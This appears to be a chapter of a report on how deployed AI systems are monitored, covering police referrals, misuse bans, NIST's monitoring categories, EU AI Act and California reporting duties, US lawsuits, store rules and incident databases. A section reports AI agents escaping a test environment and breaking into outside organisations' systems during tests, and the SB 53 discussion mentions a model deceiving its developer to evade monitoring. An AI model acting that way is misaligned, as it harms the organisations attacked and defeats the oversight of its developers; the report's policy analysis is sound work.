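Reporting might also make some people more dangerous by discouraging them from seeking help. Someone with violent thoughts they don't want to act on may stop talking about them for fear of the police, and then nobody can direct them to a doctor. This effect is very hard to measure because people who stay silent leave no conversations to count. Its size probably depends on how clearly the company explains its rules. OpenAI had already said in 2025 that it might report threats against other people, according to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, but a user who knows only that "ChatGPT tells the police" may not realise that the policy is about harming others.

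These objections are weakest when a user names a victim and a date, as in Florida. They are stronger against the looser criteria, which also cover people who have said something disturbing but haven't described a plan. For some of these people, OpenAI could instead use a feature it announced in April, which would let adults choose someone to be notified if they might need support. Notifying a friend by mistake does less harm than sending the police by mistake, though a friend can't search a house for guns.

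### Organised misuse

Some bans target groups, such as propaganda operations and criminal gangs. At OpenAI, the Intelligence and Investigations team handles these bans. One of its members focuses on misuse by groups in China, according to OpenAI's notes for a talk by the team (OpenAI, 2026).

A single conversation often doesn't reveal misuse, as with the spam accounts that Anthropic found using Clio. A request for ten short comments about a video game, for example, looks harmless. In its June 2025 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI described banning accounts, probably run from China, that had produced comments for TikTok, X and other sites. Some of the comments attacked a Taiwanese game about resisting the Chinese Communist Party. The operators had also used ChatGPT to write performance reviews describing how they ran the operation, which investigators could compare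 with the operation's social media activity.

The privacy objection is weaker for such operations, since their members are doing a job and aren't confiding in anyone. But the weakness in account linking still matters, because a paid team has more time and money than a lone user to open new accounts. It can also move to another company's model or run an open model on its own computers, where OpenAI can't see it.

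## Laws, regulators and outside scrutiny

Companies have mostly decided for themselves what to record, measure and report, with few agreed methods to guide them. NIST's AI 800-4, published in March 2026, documents how much is missing. Rao and colleagues treat a system as deployed once it is in at least partial working use, and they leave out wider questions such as how fast businesses adopt AI. They divide monitoring into six categories:

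- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
- operations: whether its servers and other infrastructure give consistent service
- human factors: whether its output is good and the system is transparent to the people using it
- security: where it is open to attack or misuse
- compliance: whether it follows laws, standards and guidelines
- large-scale impacts: whether it promotes human flourishing

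These categories come from three workshops in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. About 200 outside experts took part, along with staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants complained of a lack of trusted standards and vetted tools, and one said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". It was also unclear what to do once a monitor found something odd. These are opinions from discussions, so they show which problems practitioners notice but not how common they are. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshops than of the papers, which may mean that researchers are neglecting the subject.

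Unlike AI 800-4, the EU's AI Act imposes duties. *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* (Gauci, 2026) points out that the Act requires monitoring for which NIST found no validated methods.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The Act's main monitoring duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people for credit. They don't cover the online shop's refund assistant, which isn't high-risk. Since 2 August 2026 the assistant has had to tell customers they are dealing with an AI, a rule described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

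Suppose a software company uses an OpenAI model to build a chatbot that interviews job applicants, and a supermarket chain uses the chatbot to hire cashiers. Under the Act, OpenAI is the provider of the model, the software company is the provider of the system, and the supermarket chain is the "deployer", the organisation that uses the finished product.

| Article | Who must act | What they must do |
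|---|---|---|
| 12 | Software company | Build the chatbot so that it automatically logs events that help people spot risks and monitor its use |
| 19 | Software company | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | Supermarket | Monitor the chatbot in use, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and report serious incidents to the software company and the authorities |
| 72 | Software company | Collect and analyse data on the chatbot's performance throughout its life, following a written plan |
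| 73 | Software company | Report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority |

The Act doesn't explicitly require the logs to contain the conversations. A log of times, model versions and errors might satisfy the Act's wording, but it couldn't show whether the chatbot had asked an applicant an illegal question.

A serious incident is one that leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. According to a summary by the certification company AI CERTs, the provider has at most two days to report a widespread breach or a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 for anything else. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) says these reports should warn authorities early of harmful patterns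 and make providers accountable.

The reporting deadlines run from when the company becomes aware of the incident. If the chatbot rejected women more often than equally qualified men, that would probably count as a serious incident, but no single applicant could see the pattern. The software company would find it only by comparing results for many applicants. A company that monitors its system less carefully under Article 72 will therefore have fewer incidents to report under Article 73.

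### Which duties apply now

In July 2026 the EU postponed many of its rules for high-risk AI, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, Articles 12, 19 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with listed uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

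It is less clear when Articles 72 and 73 start to apply. They are in a different chapter, which the Omnibus didn't postpone. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* page gives 2 August 2026 as the start of incident reporting. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that both articles began to apply that day to AI in regulated products. But both articles cover only high-risk systems, and the EU postponed Article 6, which defines those systems.

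A company could therefore argue that it has no high-risk system to monitor yet. The Omnibus somewhat supports this reading, because it gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans. That is three months before companies would need a plan under this reading, but 13 months after they would otherwise have needed one. The duties are probably formally in force but have little effect until December 2027.

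Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. A chatbot that gets a new model every few months may soon lose its exemption. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

### Duties on the most capable models

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Article 55 covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. Developers of these models must test them (including with deliberate attacks), reduce any serious risks, secure them, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission says the risk assessment must also consider how autonomous a model is and how people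 use it as an agent.

A voluntary Code of Practice sets fixed deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A developer that signs it must send a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The developer also promises to keep monitoring its models after release and to give some independent evaluators free access, with a limited safe harbour for their testing.

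### What the Commission can do

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's briefing *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the Commission's powers over model providers: it can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, order corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the EU's data protection law allows fines of up to 4% of turnover, and its Digital Services Act up to 6%.

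The Commission can bring in independent experts for an evaluation under rules that took effect on 10 August (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). A separate panel of 60 scientists can raise an alert about a model by majority vote, which allows the Commission to use its powers (Future of Life Institute, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*).

The AI Office also supervises finished products if the same company made both the model and the product, as with ChatGPT and Claude. National authorities supervise most others, including the interview chatbot. The Omnibus lets the AI Office inspect the premises of companies it supervises, question their staff and order the companies to keep data. A company that refuses an inspection can face a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. An order to keep data can't recover conversations the company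 has already deleted.

The AI Office may struggle to use all these powers. Forty of its 140 staff work on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). By 26 August the Commission had sent its first information requests to more than 30 companies (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*), which leaves little more than one safety specialist per company. The AI Office also relies on outsiders, and has opened online tools for complaints from the public and confidential reports from people who work with AI providers.

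### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Days later Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Officials quoted by Euronext said that both companies told the Commission before they told the public.

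The AI Office decided that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent formal requests for more. Constantin (2026) reports this in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission's first requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation, and how the companies monitor the use of their models. In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

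Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because they happened during testing. One relevant exemption, quoted in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers models "developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research". The other covers research and testing before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions.

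The companies could argue that an agent's escape doesn't turn a laboratory test into a real-world test, and that developers will run fewer such tests if regulators punish what they reveal. The Commission could answer that a model built for sale doesn't exist solely for research. Article 55 also requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Its case would be stronger for any model already on sale when it escaped, because the exemption for testing before release would be harder to apply.

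### California's two laws

California passed two relevant laws in 2025, and both took effect on 1 January 2026. SB 243 covers companion chatbots, meaning those that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The operator must have and publish a procedure to stop the chatbot from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, which must include referring users at risk to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a child, the chatbot must remind the child at least every three hours to take a break and that it isn't human.

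From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. They have to describe their procedures and state how many crisis referrals they made in the previous calendar year, without identifying users. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

Like OpenAI's count of police referrals, these numbers will be hard to interpret. The law requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts but doesn't require companies to publish their error rates, so a high number could mean more users in distress, a better classifier or more false alarms.

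SB 243 exempts a video game character that can talk only about the game and can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. A character in Fortnite would qualify only if its safeguards reliably kept its conversation to the game, and players of live-generated games quickly test such safeguards.

California's SB 53 applies to developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. They must publish a report on each new model when they release it, and report any critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the office a summary of the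 catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

The law defines critical incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer might therefore not have to report break-ins like those of summer 2026, and would not have to report that a chatbot gave one person dangerous medical advice.

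### Investigations and lawsuits in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies on its long-standing authority to stop unfair or deceptive business practices. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies with companion chatbots, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they measure and monitor harm to children. In 2026 it began investigating possible violations of consumer protection law. It subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios (2026) reported that the FTC then demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and from people at other AI companies.

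Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, and those of eight more states followed on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. The complaints describe cases in which the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, or assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

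The FTC's investigation and the lawsuits can force a company to hand over measurements it has already made, which may be more revealing than anything it would publish, but they don't set a schedule for measuring or reporting. They may also discourage measurement, because a company that estimates how often its chatbot fails creates evidence against itself. A legal duty to measure, like the one in Article 72, reduces this problem because a company can't avoid creating that evidence by choosing not to measure.

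### Rules set by stores

Private companies that control access to customers can impose rules faster than legislators can. On Steam, for example, Valve inspects AI content made during a game's development, but for content generated while the game is running, it relies solely on the developer's description of the guardrails.

After release, Valve relies on players to report problems. When it introduced the rule in January 2024, it added a way for them to report illegal live-generated content from inside the game. The rule doesn't require the developer to keep logs, estimate a failure rate or report incidents on a schedule. As with other complaints, players won't report faults they don't mind.

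A store's main sanction is to stop selling the product, as Amazon did with AI toys. This can protect customers within days, but the store sets its own standard of proof and can act only against products it sells.

### Incident databases

Several organisations collect public records of harm from AI. The best known are the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and MIT's AI Incident Tracker. The OECD's software searches news reports for possible incidents. People submit cases to the AI Incident Database, usually with links to press articles, and editors decide which to accept. MIT's tracker classifies entries from that database, so the two aren't independent sources.

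The databases depend on press reports, so their totals partly reflect what journalists find interesting. Suppose AI systems cause 1,000 harmful incidents in a year and newspapers cover 1% of them, which adds ten entries to a database. If incidents fall to 800 the next year but newspapers cover 2% of them, the database gains 16 entries, 60% more than the year before, even though incidents fell by 20%.

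Journalists are also more likely to report some failures than others, such as a swearing Darth Vader rather than a wrong refund date. Harm in a private conversation may never reach a journalist, particularly if the victim doesn't realise that the chatbot was wrong. Rao and colleagues also cite a finding that each database uses its own criteria, so a reader can't simply add or compare their totals. The databases are more useful as collections of examples, which red-teamers can turn into tests for their own products.

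### Linked government monitoring

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop argue in *Position* that governments should collect and combine more information about where companies have built AI models into products, how people use those products, and what incidents and other effects follow. They point to industries that already share such information.

If several hospitals treated patients who had taken a dangerous dose of a painkiller on a chatbot's advice, they would know about the injuries but not which model gave the advice. The company that runs the chatbot would have the conversations but wouldn't know that anyone was hurt. The model's developer would know when it changed the model and might know nothing else. An office with information from all three could see whether the injuries began with a particular update.

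Usage figures would make the comparison much more informative. If 30 injuries followed ten million medical conversations with the old model and another 30 followed one million with the new one, the new model's injury rate would be ten times as high. An incident database alone would show 30 cases for each. Different organisations likewise held different parts of the evidence before the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

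The privacy objection is serious because linking records can identify people. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that the times and details of an AI agent's activities could reveal its user even if the record contains no name. A government that could match conversations to medical records might also use them for other purposes, such as immigration enforcement. Companies could instead send only weekly counts for each model version, and the government could ask for details after a serious incident. Counts would protect users much better, but they could miss a rare harm that nobody had thought to count.

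Cost is a particular problem for small businesses. Participants in NIST's workshops named money, computing power and qualified staff among the barriers to monitoring, and each new reporting duty adds paperwork. SB 53 uses a revenue threshold to exempt smaller companies from some duties. But a law that exempted companies based on size would not have covered FoloToy, which was a small company when its teddy bear told researchers where to find knives. Small deployers would spend less if they only had to report incidents and large developers supplied the usage figures.

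Companies also object that the data would expose trade secrets. Usage figures could show competitors which products are selling, and a detailed incident report could show attackers how to repeat a jailbreak. Regulators can keep such material confidential, and SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. But confidentiality also prevents outside researchers from checking the regulator's conclusions. Researchers could still use public collections of chatbot conversations such as WildChat, although these give only rough estimates of failure rates.

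The case for linking data is strongest for incident reports and usage counts, because together they can reveal a dangerous update without giving the government anyone's conversations. Routine government access to conversations would need much stronger evidence that usage counts aren't enough.
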